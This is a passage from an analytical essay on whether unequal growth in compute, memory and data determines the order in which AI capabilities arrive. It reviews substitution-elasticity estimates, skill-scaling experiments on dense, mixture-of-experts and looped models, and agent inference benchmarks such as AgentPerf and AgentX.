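Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. But useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, so they also estimated a version in which the compute input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that must be used in fixed proportions.

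The two versions give different results because they use different prices for the same spending. One uses the price of compute, which fell substantially relative to wages, so rising spending on compute looks like a switch to the cheaper input. The other uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because experiments grew faster than compute prices fell, so the same spending looks like something companies couldn't avoid.

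The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute. Using the wrong ratio would change the elasticity only if the true ratio shifted over the decade. The baseline estimate is also fragile. It fell to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, although they describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both of them helped write, calls the findings inconclusive.

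Forethought gives a reason to doubt the second version. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of possible frontier-scale experiments has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have steadily slowed, but it hasn't. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways to work around a compute shortage, including cheaper experiments and better extrapolation from small ones.

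Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates measures substitution between hardware inputs. Companies hire researchers and rent compute separately, at separate prices, but a chip comes with its memory and bandwidth attached. A comparable estimate for hardware would require data on how operators choose between chips with different proportions of compute, memory and bandwidth as prices change. The study also concerns how companies improve algorithms, not how they serve users. It still matters indirectly, because if researchers can replace compute, a company short of some hardware input can assign more people to finding ways to use less of it, which speeds up induced innovation.

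The results of hardware studies can also depend on specification. The memory on a chip has grown in bytes, but the number of full-length contexts it can hold may have shrunk because context windows have grown so much.

Some models of AI progress assume an elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could keep accelerating AI research with a fixed stock of chips. It sets the elasticity between research tasks at 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83. The central value comes from Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, and comparable models draw on economy-wide data about capital and labour. Because the whole range is below 1, the slower of two kinds of progress always sets the long-run pace: growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do, or growth in how much work it does per unit of compute. Once a model assumes complements, how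 strongly the inputs complement each other matters much less than how fast they grow. Uncertainty about the elasticity accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty in the outcome, while uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45%.

### From unequal growth to an order of arrival

The argument that input growth determines the order in which AI capabilities arrive requires several premises, only some of which depend on strong complementarity (an elasticity of substitution well below 1).

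| Premise | Needs strong complementarity? | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow at different rates, and the differences last | No | Extra spending on whatever is scarce |
| Abilities use the inputs in different proportions | No | New model designs |
| Developers can't replace a scarce input in time | Yes, this is what the term means | Induced innovation |
| Progress in each ability follows its scarcest input | Yes | An elasticity near or above 1 |
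| Companies don't shift inputs towards abilities that lag | No | Customers who want the lagging ability more |
| The forecast allows for how much more of each input an ability needs | No | Poor estimates of those needs |

The first and third premises are in tension. The harder a scarce input is to replace, the more its price rises in a shortage, and the more manufacturers earn by expanding supply. Strong complementarity therefore gives manufacturers a reason to close the gap in growth rates that the forecast relies on.

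Capabilities can also arrive in a particular order without strong complementarity. Suppose video generation depends mainly on the fast input and agents mainly on the slow one, each with a Cobb-Douglas function that gives the main input a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. At the growth rates from the earlier example, video output grows 21-fold in three years and agent output 3.2-fold, and the gap keeps widening.

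With fixed proportions, the gap eventually stops widening. Suppose video needs four units of the fast input for each unit of the slow one, agents need the reverse, and each service starts with equal amounts of both. Video grows 6.9-fold in three years and agents 1.7-fold, but after 16 months the slow input limits video too, and from then on both grow 20% a year. The slowest input therefore limits growth to the same rate for every ability that needs it, and any remaining order among those abilities comes from how much of that input each requires. With an elasticity of substitution above 1, growth rates also converge, but towards that of the fast input.

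Abilities can therefore keep growing at different rates only if the elasticity is close to 1, or if developers can replace scarce inputs more easily for some abilities than for others. Scarce inputs may be hardest to replace in robot control, which depends on recordings of real robots. They look easier to replace for long context and agents, because new attention designs have already saved a lot of memory.

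Companies can also narrow the gaps by moving resources. *Capital Deepening and Nonbalanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2008) models a two-sector economy in which capital becomes more plentiful. Output grows faster in the sector that uses more capital, while capital and labour shift towards the other. An AI company that finds video easy to expand and agents hard could similarly give agents a growing share of its chips. Agents would then arrive sooner than one would predict from their inputs alone, but video would advance more slowly.

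## Training experiments on which inputs improve which skills

Any forecast based on input growth assumes that skills depend on the inputs in different proportions. Researchers can test this by training many small models with the same total compute, dividing it differently in each, and measuring which skills improve.

### Parameters or data

In a dense model, every parameter is active for every token. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP can train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion tokens. The larger model needs twice as much memory.

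In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters, using nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest error on 19 test sets, some about general knowledge and some about code. They used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is harder to define. They formed their hypotheses on nine of the sets and checked them on the other ten. In both groups, the best model size for knowledge questions was larger than the standard recommendation for a given budget, while the best size for code was smaller, with more training text.

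The training text could have caused this difference, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% was code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied the share of code from 11% to over 80%, and the share of factual text from 22% to 85%. Adding text relevant to a skill raised the best model size for that skill. But at the same share of relevant text, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, perhaps because facts are harder to compress. The best sizes matched only when the training text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material. They ran this check only at the smallest compute budget, because larger ones would have required training over 1,000 more models.

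The choice of evaluation data has a modest effect on the best model size, and the effect seems to shrink with scale. At the smallest budget, the best size varied by over 30% depending on whether Roberts and colleagues measured error on web pages or on code, compared with a little over 10% at the three largest budgets. Even by the lowest published estimate, the memory on a chip grows by 10% in about half a year.

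### Separating memory from compute

Extra parameters in a dense model always bring extra compute per token, but extra experts in a mixture-of-experts model only take up memory.

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) used this property in *Mixture of Parrots*, an early comparison of memorization and reasoning. They trained models to memorize invented phone books with 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book from which each model could recall at least 90% of the numbers. The size of that book depended on the model's total parameters. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many.

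They also trained models to find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50 points. Adding experts barely improved accuracy, which depended on the number of active parameters. They proved that if a one-layer model is too narrow, it can't solve some network problems however many experts it has. This is because the information a token gathers from the rest of the text has to fit within the layer's width, which extra experts don't increase.

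Jelassi and colleagues then trained language models on about 65 billion tokens and found a similar split. With the same total number of parameters, mixture-of-experts models matched dense ones on factual questions but did worse on mathematics and common sense. The dense models used far more compute per token, so the result suggests that reasoning needs that compute, and it isn't evidence that extra experts harm reasoning.

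Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical. The models had 8 to 256 experts per layer, with 2 to 16 active for each token. Adding experts kept lowering the training error and raising scores on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. But scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose at first and then fell.

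Models scored best on mathematics with around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Among models with the same ratio, those with more active experts did better. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that a very sparse model spreads its training text over so many experts that each gets too little of it to learn to reason, although the extra capacity still helps the model store facts.

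Nakamura and colleagues found the same pattern in two tests of Python programming, after training on a mixture that was mostly code. It persisted when they removed GSM8K problems and close imitations from the training text. Reinforcement learning and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised scores, but neither removed the decline. With even more answers, the decline shrank for models with eight active experts but grew for models with two.

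The division between memory and reasoning depends partly on how researchers label the tests. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, as a memorization test, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a commonsense reasoning test.

The content of the training text also matters. When Nakamura and colleagues trained one of their models on a trillion tokens instead of 125 billion, its TriviaQA score rose from 28% to 54%, while its GSM8K score rose only from 32% to 36%. They attribute the result to the extra text, which was mostly general web pages with little mathematics. If they are right, the result doesn't show that recall needs more data than mathematics does.

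The largest models may be trained on enough text to avoid the decline. At 20 tokens per total parameter, a trillion-parameter model like Kimi K2.6 would need 20 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Nakamura and colleagues expect that larger datasets could favour sparser models, even for reasoning.

### Later tests of the split

Looped models run the same layers several times, which adds compute without adding parameters. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that looping did not increase how many invented facts a model could store, in experiments on models with 1 million to 40 million parameters. Ordinary models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, according to earlier measurements cited in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026). At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store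 at most about 250 gigabytes of facts.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares looped and ordinary models at equal training compute. The ordinary models were better at factual recall at every budget, and their lead generally grew as the looped models used more loops. On mathematical word problems, the two kinds of model differed no more than repeated runs of the same model did. These results confirm that recall depends on parameters, but they don't show that shifting compute from parameters to loops improves reasoning. Extra loops may help more at inference. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), they let models chain together more facts than any training example had required.

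A result in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) fits the idea that reasoning needs active compute and enough data. The paper holds total parameters and the fraction of active experts constant. Adding experts then leaves fewer parameters for the parts of the model that every token uses, so active compute falls and performance gets worse.

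Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, tested what happens when models train repeatedly on the same text. Dense models with 80 million parameters could repeat their data more than eight times with little harm. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to perform worse at four repetitions, and by 32 they did much worse than the dense models. The damage depended on total parameters. But strong masking, which discourages memorization, kept the mixture-of-experts models ahead even beyond 64 repetitions, so better training methods can relieve a shortage of data.

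*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports that sparser models reached a lower training error at all five compute budgets tested. This is consistent with the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, in which training error also kept falling while mathematics scores got worse.

A more serious challenge comes from *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which adds a table of stored information about short word sequences to a mixture-of-experts model. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tests, and by 3.4 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although one would expect such a table mainly to help recall. The paper's proposed explanation is that the table saves the model's early layers from reconstructing common phrases, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning. If so, extra memory can improve reasoning by freeing compute, and recall and reasoning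 are less separate than the phone-book experiment suggests.

### What the results mean for hardware

A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, while its active parameters and training tokens determine how much compute it takes to train. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) calculates the best design for different amounts of memory at a fixed training budget. With 3 gigabytes for weights, the best model has 1.0 billion active parameters, 8 experts and layers that run twice. With 10 gigabytes, it has 1.6 billion active parameters, 16 experts and layers that run once. A developer short of memory can partly compensate by reusing layers.

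| Skill | What improves it most | Inputs this requires | Ways around a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Total parameters | Memory capacity | Lookup tables outside HBM |
| Mathematics | Active parameters, with enough text per total parameter | Compute and mathematical text | Denser models, stronger regularization |
| Code | Training tokens | Compute and code | A larger share of code in the training text |

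Compute per chip has grown faster than memory capacity. If input growth determines the order in which capabilities arrive, mathematics and code should improve faster than a model's unaided recall of facts.

However, memory for weights is not especially scarce. A rack of Nvidia's Rubin chips could hold Kimi K2.6's weights about 40 times over, and operators mostly need the remaining space for users' KV caches. Lookup tables can also sit in a server's ordinary memory, because the system can compute in advance which entries the model will need. The link between recall and memory is well supported, but it gives little reason to expect a long delay in recall.

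### How training costs rise with task length

Long tasks make it harder to tell which actions led to success. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated this problem by training a model to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct label. Each label affects only its own reward, but they made the training algorithm also credit earlier labels, over a horizon of 1 to 256 steps. This let them lengthen the horizon without changing the task.

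Their theory divides the random noise in each training update into two parts. One comes from the task itself, and the other comes from crediting the wrong actions. For a horizon of *h* steps, the total variance is approximately

Σ + Π(*h* + 1/*h* − 2),

where Σ and Π don't depend on *h*. With a horizon of one step, the second part vanishes. For long horizons, it grows almost in proportion to *h*. Averaging over more examples reduces noise, and twice the variance requires twice as many examples. The number of examples needed should therefore be roughly *a* + *bh*, where *a* and *b* are constants.

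The measured number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy followed this formula closely, though less so for short horizons and larger models. The formula implies that lengthening a task may add little to the training needed at first. If *a* were 50 times *b*, going from a 1-step task to a 10-step task would increase the number of training steps by 18%, while going from 100 steps to 1,000 would increase it sevenfold.

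A longer horizon raised the compute needed to train a model of a given size, but had little effect on how fast the best model size grew with the compute budget. Some forecasts of advanced AI use this kind of relationship to estimate training compute from task length. Task length might also help explain why some tasks need much more compute than others. Hilton and colleagues estimate that a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training to play the video game Dota 2 as to label digits.

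Real tasks differ from the digit exercise in ways that could raise or lower the amount of training needed. Each digit is independent of the previous one, so the model never has to plan or explore. Hilton and colleagues also doubt whether the fixed term *a* becomes negligible in realistic tasks. For a language agent, the training needed could rise faster than the formula predicts, because each step adds to the text the agent must take into account later. But an agent might also need less training, because it starts with skills from earlier training, whereas these models started from scratch.

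Recent work on reinforcement learning offers better predictions and methods that use less compute, but little direct evidence on how the compute needed rises with the length of realistic tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute in two game environments. In one of them, Craftax, the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute, which makes long extrapolations riskier.

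*Elastic Horizon* (2026) considers language agents that receive a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of a task. A 50-turn attempt then provides no more feedback than a 5-turn one, although the model generates about ten times as many responses. *Elastic Horizon* proposes raising the turn limit as agents become more competent, instead of always allowing the maximum.

Hilton and colleagues also calculate that training a model that is much cheaper to run than its environment is usually wasteful. When a software test or website is expensive to simulate, a larger model that learns from fewer attempts can cost less overall. Developers working with slow environments therefore have a reason to use more compute and memory per attempt.

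### Does the frequency of skills set the order?

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose a different explanation for the order in which models acquire skills. They suggest that a model learns separate units, called quanta, such as a fact or a rule for continuing a number sequence, starting with those that are useful most often.

Suppose the *k*th most useful unit helps with a share of the text proportional to *k* to the power −(α + 1), where α is a positive constant. After the model has learned the first *n* units, the remaining units help with a share of the text proportional to *n* to the power −α. The average error therefore falls smoothly as the model learns more units, even if it learns each one suddenly.

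If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles the number of units the model can hold. If the model must instead see a fixed number of examples of each unit, a unit that is useful a tenth as often needs ten times as much text. In both cases, the model learns the units in the same order, which the data determine, and the scarce input limits how many it learns.

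Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask asks whether three particular digits in a string of 100 ones and zeros add up to an odd number. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, and roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. The experiment shows that how often a skill appears in the training data can affect when a network learns it, but it used data designed to suit this mechanism.

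The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues used the way error fell with model size in the Pythia language models to predict that a plot of skill frequency against rank, on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of −1.08. To estimate the slope, they took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the model's weights in similar ways. The estimate was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so it is consistent with the prediction but also with many other slopes.

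Later studies keep the idea that models learn skills in an order but describe the learning process differently. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that models learn many units gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the original model usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps. The paper's own "domino" model, in which the time to learn a skill can grow in proportion to the skill's rank, seems to match published results better.

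*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple skills in nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The timing varied, but the order was similar across models, and skills tended to appear after the simpler ones they build on. This suggests that data and prerequisites determine the order more than model size does, at least for simple skills during initial training. It also suggests that the order doesn't depend only on how common a skill is in the training data, since a common skill may appear only after a rarer one it depends on.

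The quantization model can't explain the mathematics results of Nakamura and colleagues. In the model, extra parameters only add room for more units, so they should never make a skill worse. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out the trade-off between parameters and data in real networks.

Developers can change how often skills appear in the training text. When Roberts and colleagues increased the share of code, error on code fell more than it did when they kept the original mixture and moved to the next larger compute budget. Each budget was about 2.2 times the previous one on average. If skills arrive in order of frequency, that order therefore depends partly on developers' choices and on which data they can obtain. Where nobody can easily supply more examples, as with robot recordings, the frequency account and the scarce-input account predict the same delay.

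### From small models to frontier models

The largest budget in the experiments by Roberts and colleagues was about 1/7,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4, and developers have since trained larger models. The successful predictions by Zheng and colleagues were for games and covered only a 100-fold range. The experiments mostly tested short questions and programs, so they don't directly measure the inputs needed for video, robot control or tasks that take days.

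Poor tuning can also make small models misleading. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters using many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update. They could estimate a reliable trend with 256 combinations per model size, but not with 16. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An apparent difference between small models may therefore come from their settings, and may disappear in larger models that are easier to tune. Nakamura and colleagues varied some settings and still found the decline in mathematics, but they tried far fewer combinations.

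Researchers also disagree about whether it matters how compute is divided between parameters and tokens once models reach the same training error. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their error is equal. But Nakamura and colleagues found that models with more active compute were better at mathematics at equal error, and Jelassi and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models were better at factual recall. If the equal-error rule holds for frontier models, shifting compute between parameters and tokens will raise or lower all skills together, so such shifts can't explain why one skill matures before another.

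Studies of full-size models can't yet show which inputs improve which skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) relates the compute used in initial training to the best accuracy models achieve after further training. On four of six tasks, the relationship stayed fairly stable as newer models came out. But compute combines parameters and training tokens, so the results can't show which of the two each skill depended on.

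## Hardware tests with long-context and agent workloads

Engineers can run a trained model on different machines with the same requests and see how much each hardware difference matters. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are the cleanest pair to compare because they have the same compute but different memory.

A compute-bound task should run no faster on the H200 than on the H100, and one that depends only on bandwidth should run at most 43% faster, because the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Amazon Web Services, which rents out both chips, rates the H100 at about 3.5 times the throughput of the L4, a small Nvidia chip, and the H200 at about 3.8 times, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). By these ratings, the H200 is about 9% faster but costs about 17% more, so it is slightly worse value for ordinary work. The ratings are rounded and general-purpose,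 with no separate figure for long contexts.

Long contexts could widen the gap between the H100 and the H200 a lot, because KV caches can use only the memory that the weights leave free. Kimi K2.6's weights would leave 140 gigabytes free on a server with eight H100s and 628 on one with eight H200s. By calculation, the H200 server could therefore hold about 140 sessions of 128,000 tokens, 4.5 times the H100 server's 31. The two main agent benchmarks, AgentPerf and AgentX, do little to test this estimate because they mostly compare the H200 with newer chips.

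### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced an index that rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies explains that the index keeps the workload fixed and expresses each chip's modelled capacity in GB300-equivalents. By that account, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agent work, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit compute. A GB300 in a 72-chip rack also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, although both use the same generation of silicon.

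In eight-chip servers, the B300's figure is about 13 times the H100's (25 divided by 1.9). No single specification improved that much. The B300 has 2.4 times the bandwidth and 3.6 times the memory, and even its 4-bit compute is only 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit compute. But the memory left for caches can grow 13-fold. With Kimi K2.6 loaded, eight B300s have about 1,800 gigabytes free, compared with 140 on eight H100s. The exact match is partly luck, because free memory depends on the model's size, but it shows how a moderate increase in memory can greatly increase the number of agents a server can hold.

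In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales. Over the year, capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so capacity per unit of compute rose by nearly 80%. If the index gives each type of chip a fixed score, this extra growth comes from buyers moving to newer chips.

Growth of this kind ends when the switch is complete. By the index's figures, a GB300 does ten times as much agent work per unit of 8-bit compute as an H100. Suppose the world had only these two chips, and the GB300's share of total compute rose from 30% to 62% in a year. Capacity per unit of compute would rise by about 80%. Finishing the switch would add about another 50%, and then capacity would grow no faster than compute until the next redesign.

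The estimate also depends on the setup. In May 2026, Epoch AI modelled inference capacity as growing 3.4 times a year for both short and long requests. It assumed that every chip was in a 72-chip rack, so the model excluded any gains from moving to racks of that size from smaller groups. It also treated each request as a single turn.

Even so, the November figure counts against the prediction that agents should become affordable later than video.

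### AgentPerf and AgentX

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures real systems with its AgentPerf benchmark, which replays recordings of coding agents that fixed problems in public software projects (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). Sessions last up to 200 turns. Requests average 27,000 input tokens, and the longest have about 131,000.

The test doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a service target, then searches for the highest number the system can sustain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the target speed is 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second per agent. Three-quarters of requests must reach that speed, and 95% must receive their first token within 10, 5 or 3 seconds, respectively.

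NVIDIA summarises the result as up to 20 times more agents per megawatt on GB300 racks than on Hopper chips. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of 24. Per chip, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4, a ratio of 41. The per-chip ratio is higher because each GB300 draws more power, about 940 watts to the H200's 540 by these figures. Artificial Analysis counts only the power of the processor and its memory, which probably overstates the racks' advantage, since they need extra switches to link their chips.

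A 41-fold gain over the H200 is surprisingly large, given that Epoch AI's index shows a 25-fold gain over the weaker H100. The model's size may be one reason, since DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights, at half a byte per parameter, would fill 800 of the 1,128 gigabytes of memory in an eight-chip H200 server. Tuning may be another, since Nvidia submitted the GB300's software setup, while Artificial Analysis built the H200's itself and warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement.

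SemiAnalysis' benchmark, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), uses longer sessions. It replays 393 anonymised sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded from its own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Contexts reach a million tokens. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and one request in a hundred had more than 675,000 input tokens. The cache can supply over 95% of the input. Sessions also launch short-lived helper agents with fresh contexts, which cause bursts of prefill.

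These features make AgentX a test of whole systems. According to SemiAnalysis, the results depend on cache capacity, transfers between servers and request routing, as well as chip speed. SemiAnalysis keeps its older tests, which use fixed input and output lengths, for comparing chips.

Nvidia reports that on AgentX, a GB300 rack has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 server when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times when running Kimi K3. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each. An eight-chip H200 server has less than that, so operators must spread the model over several servers with slower links between them. Quilici and colleagues add that Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, a popular open program for running models, haven't concentrated on tuning Kimi K3's performance on Hopper chips such as the H200. The 80-fold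 figure therefore reflects both the H200 server's limited memory and the limited work on tuning.

Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Nvidia measured 30 times as much throughput per megawatt on a Rubin rack as on a GB300 rack. A Rubin chip has only 3.5 times the GB300's 8-bit compute and 2.75 times its bandwidth, with the same memory capacity and the same 72 chips per rack. The "up to" also matters here, because the 30-fold figure applies at 160 tokens per second for each user. That is probably close to the GB300's top speed, where it can serve very few users at once.

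A single system's output can vary even more than that with its load. In another benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, a Rubin system handling 1,536 simultaneous requests generated 48,929 tokens per second, or 32 per request, according to Nexithon Technologies. With five requests, it generated 804 tokens per second, or 161 per request.

### Memory, links, number formats and software

AgentX comes closest to isolating memory capacity when it compares eight-chip B200 and B300 servers. The B300 has 50% more memory, with the same bandwidth and 8-bit compute, though it also has more 4-bit compute. Quilici and colleagues give these figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

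| | B200 server | B300 server |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous sessions | 196 | 384 |
| Tokens of cache that fit in HBM | 22 million | 43 million |
| Input found in HBM | 73% | 91% |
| Input found in the server's ordinary memory | Nearly 20% | 1.4% |

The weights take up the same space on both servers, so the B300's extra memory nearly doubled the room for caches. The B200 server had to fetch far more from ordinary memory even with about half as many sessions. After Quilici and colleagues adjusted for the cost of owning and running the servers, the two performed similarly, although the B300 could reach a higher maximum. The extra memory let a server run more agents but didn't make each agent much cheaper.

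The H200's performance per dollar was competitive with the B200's at low loads, but at high loads the H200 ran out of HBM. Moving caches to ordinary memory then made users wait unreasonably long.

Operators can also add memory outside the chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which WEKA, which sells storage systems, and Nebius, a cloud company, ran 512 coding sessions at a time on one eight-chip B300 server for eight hours. Adding shared flash storage for the caches raised output 3.7-fold. The share of successful requests that received a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. Without the storage, 60% of the chips' prefill work was recomputing text they had already processed.

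In this test, memory replaced compute, but the comparison overstates how much most operators would gain from flash, because the baseline kept caches only in HBM. In AgentX, storing DeepSeek V4's caches in ordinary memory raised throughput by 82% compared with recomputing them. An operator who already stores caches this way would gain less from flash.

Estimates of the benefit from linking more chips vary widely. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 running DeepSeek R1 generated 941 tokens per second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack. That 4.4-fold gain is more than twice the 1.9-fold gain in Epoch AI's index. In AgentX's tests of MiniMax M3, a model of 432 billion parameters, eight-chip servers gave more throughput for their cost than racks did. The program that routes requests could become the bottleneck in the racks,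 and engineers hadn't yet tuned the software that spreads this model over many chips. A model this small also fits easily in one server, so a rack helps it less.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the number format. A B300 using 4-bit numbers did 12 times as much work per dollar as an H100 on the model Qwen3.5, but the two chips differ in nearly everything else. Storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't reduce the size of the KV cache unless the operator also stores the cache in fewer bits, so the benefit should shrink as contexts get longer and the cache accounts for more of the memory traffic.

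Software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. Wing reports that AMD's MI355X served Qwen3.5 at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after three changes to an open-source program. This 19-fold gain mostly reflects how poor the first version was, but some gains come from improving software that was already well tuned. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that B200s using the optimiser Maxwell reached three times vLLM's peak throughput on AgentX with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and beat every comparable published GB300 result. doubleAI has an interest in this result because it developed Maxwell.

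Some software changes improve one kind of performance but worsen another. Quilici and colleagues describe a change that made the system alternate more often between reading new input and writing output. It raised total output by 141%, but the median wait for a first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

The evidence that agent work benefits from more memory is strong because the gain appears when most other things stay the same. It is much less certain how much of a 20-fold or 80-fold improvement comes from hardware.

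### Vendors' involvement

Chip companies took part in both benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes the project behind AgentX as independent, vendor neutral and reproducible, and SemiAnalysis publishes its data, code and test logs. Engineers from Nvidia and AMD contributed to the benchmark and improved the software it runs. Buyers benefit from such tuning, so it doesn't make the results unrealistic, but older chips look worse if nobody tunes them.

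Vendors can also choose which result to advertise. Amazon submitted results for its Trainium3 chip in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the chip achieved up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar. But the GB300 rack returned its first token sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). The comparison did not include Nvidia's newer Rubin racks.

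### Affordability and reliability

AgentPerf and AgentX replay recorded sessions, so they measure how cheaply a system can serve an agent, not whether the agent would finish its task. Cheaper serving can make an ability that already works affordable at scale, but it doesn't make a single attempt more likely to succeed.

A test of speed alone can miss errors in serving software. Quilici and colleagues describe a test in which a model had to find details planted in a shared text of 127,500 tokens. It found 2 of 128 because the serving software had put cached data in the wrong places. After a fix, it found all 128. AgentPerf includes accuracy checks to stop operators from sacrificing quality for speed.

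Lower costs can improve reliability by letting users run an agent more times on the same budget. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 97% of the time. This helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Failures may also not be independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task may fail in the same way every time.

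Reliability has lagged behind capacity on at least one test of everyday work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the organization's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

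## Evidence from shortages and export controls

If bottlenecks set the order in which abilities arrive, a sudden cut in one input should delay the abilities that use it most and not the others. Two recent episodes come close to testing this. In 2026, demand for AI outgrew the supply of chips and memory. Since 2022, the US government has limited which chips Chinese companies can buy, and it has changed the restricted input several times.

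### The shortage of 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity almost triples each year. But the demand estimate is based on the tokens that Google and other providers processed. For that number to grow faster than capacity, providers must have used idle chips, improved their software or switched to smaller models. Demand for large models may therefore have grown more slowly than tenfold a year.

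Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much of it as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could supply the upper figure for requests of 25,000 tokens, but only an eighth of it for requests of 128,000. A shortage should therefore affect long agent sessions first.

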